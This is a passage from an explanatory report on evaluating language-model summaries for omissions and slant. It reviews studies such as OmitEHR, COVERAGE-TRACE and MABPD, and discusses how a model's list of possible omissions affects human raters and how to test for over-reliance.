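The developers compared *OmitEHR* with a pipeline in which a language model also judged importance. The two clinicians reviewed ten candidates per summary from each system, without knowing which system had produced them. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of *OmitEHR*'s ten candidates, compared with 3.3 for the other pipeline. The relative difference was larger for candidates that both clinicians confirmed, which averaged 2.8 for *OmitEHR* and 0.7 for the other pipeline. The check took less than 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents per summary.

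These figures measure how many of the candidates were worth showing, but not how many omissions the system missed. To count those, the clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences for each hospital stay. The 100 sentences the system selects include only about half of those that a clinician's summary reflects, so it can't report omissions among the rest.

The system would also learn clinicians' bad habits. If they rarely mentioned that a patient lived alone, it would learn to treat this as unimportant. A council would need a large archive of reports with good summaries to build a similar system, and few councils are likely to have one.

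### Changing a fact in the source

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, avoid asking a model for a verdict. They test whether the wording of a summary depends on a particular fact:

1. Choose a fact in the source, such as "nearly three quarters of primary schools" doing well.
2. Have a language model calculate how likely the exact words of the summary are, given the source.
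3. Replace the fact in the source with a plausible alternative, such as "nearly two thirds", and leave the summary alone.
4. Calculate the likelihood again. If the summary mentions three quarters, its words should now be less likely. If it leaves the figure out, the change should make little difference.

The team repeats this with up to three alternatives and averages the results. They tried the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which only one summary in each pair contained the chosen fact. Given one summary of each kind at random, the method would pick the incomplete one 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the language model. The best method that only compared texts would do so 64% of the time.

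However, the likelihood also changes when someone rewords the source without changing its meaning. In one example, replacing "simple" with "straightforward" reversed the result. When the team subtracted the effect of such rewording, accuracy fell to 59–62%. Much of the original accuracy may therefore come from words that the source and the summary share. Good summaries often reword facts, and the test might wrongly treat those facts as missing.

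The omissions were also unusual. In the examples that Karkehabadi and colleagues give, the "incomplete" summary replaces the fact with something vaguer, such as "a large share of primary schools". A summary that never mentioned schools would be a different test. An automatic check found faults in 12 of the 80 pairs, although excluding those pairs barely changed the results.

A larger problem for a council is that the tester has to choose the fact first, which is the hardest part of the work.

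### Looking for slant without the source

A model that sees only the summary has the same difficulty as a reader. *MABPD* (Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues, 2026) describes a news-bias detector in which three copies of a language model check a text for loaded wording, weak evidence and one-sided framing, then settle their disagreements in a structured debate. On 4,121 sentences that experts had labelled biased or neutral, the detector missed 15% of the biased sentences and wrongly flagged 16% of the neutral ones.

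The team sorted 100 of the misses by hand and attributed 46 to omission, 32 to the choice of sources and 22 to subtle framing. The design made it likely that omissions would be missed, because a claim of bias counts in the debate only if it comes with a quotation from the text, and nobody can quote a fact that isn't there. The rule protects neutral articles from vague accusations, but it also excludes evidence about what the text left out, which is the only possible evidence of slant by selection.

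The 46% is a rough figure, and it is a share of the detector's misses, so it doesn't measure what proportion of omissions the detector overlooks. The sentences average 31 words, and the detector judged each one without the article around it. It is hard to see how anyone could be sure what a single sentence had left out. Joshi and colleagues say that identifying omissions takes outside knowledge.

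A summary is easier to check for slant than a news article because the facts it omits are in its source. A model can list the facts in the bus-lane report, label each one by the side it favours and look for them in summary B. It would find all four favourable facts and none of the unfavourable ones. People on both sides should check the labels, because a model that labels falling shop takings as neutral would understate the slant.

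### Giving the model's list to a rater

The model's list is more useful as a starting point for a rater than as a final judgement. For summary B, one entry could read "the scheme ran £1.4m over budget", followed by the sentence from the report and its page number. The rater would then check whether the report supports the entry and the summary omits it, and decide whether the councillors needed it.

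Raters seem to benefit from this kind of help, as they did in Saunders's and Bedi's experiments.

A list of possible omissions can be longer if a rater will check it than if it triggers an automatic alarm. When Fox and colleagues changed their rule to flag missing supporting facts as well as critical ones, detection rose from 24.6% to 59.0%, but false alarms rose from 2.7% to 35.7%. That is too many for a system that works alone, but a rater who can see the quotation can dismiss a poor candidate quickly, so the extra false alarms may be worth it. *OmitEHR*'s lists of ten candidates, about half of which were worth raising, give a rough idea of what a rater might see.

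The model's list of omissions will have gaps, since models are better at judging items than at producing a complete set. Chen and colleagues point out that a review which only removes items makes this worse, because it shortens the list without adding what was missing. Raters should therefore write down the omissions they find before they see the model's list. This takes longer, but it lets the tester see what the raters and the model each contributed. The tester should also use a model from a different family than the one that wrote the summary, to reduce the chance that both overlook the same facts.

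The list can be slanted too. If it includes the fall in shop takings and the overspend but none of the favourable facts that another summary omitted, a conscientious rater could make the summary one-sided by correcting it. Before using the lists, the tester should count how many candidates favour each side across a batch of reports.

### Testing whether the list helps

When a model gives raters a list of possible omissions, they can get worse at finding unlisted ones if they check the list and stop reading. An average improvement can hide this, because raters may find more of the listed omissions.

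Suppose raters working alone find 50% of all omissions, and raters given a model's list of omissions find 80% of those on the list but only 30% of those not on it. The list then helps raters find more omissions overall only if it includes more than 40% of them.

| Share of omissions on the list | Found with the list | Found without it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 50% |

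With these invented figures, a list helps the raters only if it contains more than 40% of the omissions. Fox's stricter rule, at 24.6%, would make the raters worse, while the looser one, at 59.0%, would make them better, provided that its flags named the right facts. A list with very few false alarms could therefore do more harm than a longer one with more false alarms.

To measure the effect of the list, the tester should have raters check some randomly chosen summaries without it. Comparing these with the rest shows how the list affects detection, false alarms and checking time. The raters should have the same instructions and time limit in both cases.

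The tester also needs planted omissions that aren't on the list. They can plant many, run the model and keep the ones it misses. These are realistic, but many may be the least harmful kind, where the summary still states the missing fact elsewhere. The tester can also remove a correct candidate from the list. For example, one group of raters can get a list that includes the overspend, another a list without it, and a third no list. If raters whose list lacks the overspend find it less often than those with no list, the list has made them less careful. Detecting a fall from 50% to 30% takes about 90 judgments in each group.

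The list should also include a few false candidates. For example, summary B mentions the faster bus journeys in its first sentence, so raters who agree that it leaves them out are approving entries without checking. *OmitEHR* included no such items and acknowledges that it can't tell how often its clinicians would have accepted a bad candidate.

The clinicians in that study also read a short model-written background note on each candidate, which may have influenced them. To measure that influence, the tester can show raters only the fact and the quotation, record their judgment, then reveal the model's reasons and see whether the judgment changes. If the reasons change judgments of false candidates as often as judgments of real ones, raters are better off without them.

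Raters who are careful during a two-day trial may trust the model's list of omissions more after six months, especially if it is usually right. A council that adopts such a system can check for this during routine work by continuing to plant occasional omissions that are not on the list, then correcting each summary before councillors see it. If raters miss these omissions more often than they did in the trial, one person can review the list while another reads the report without it.
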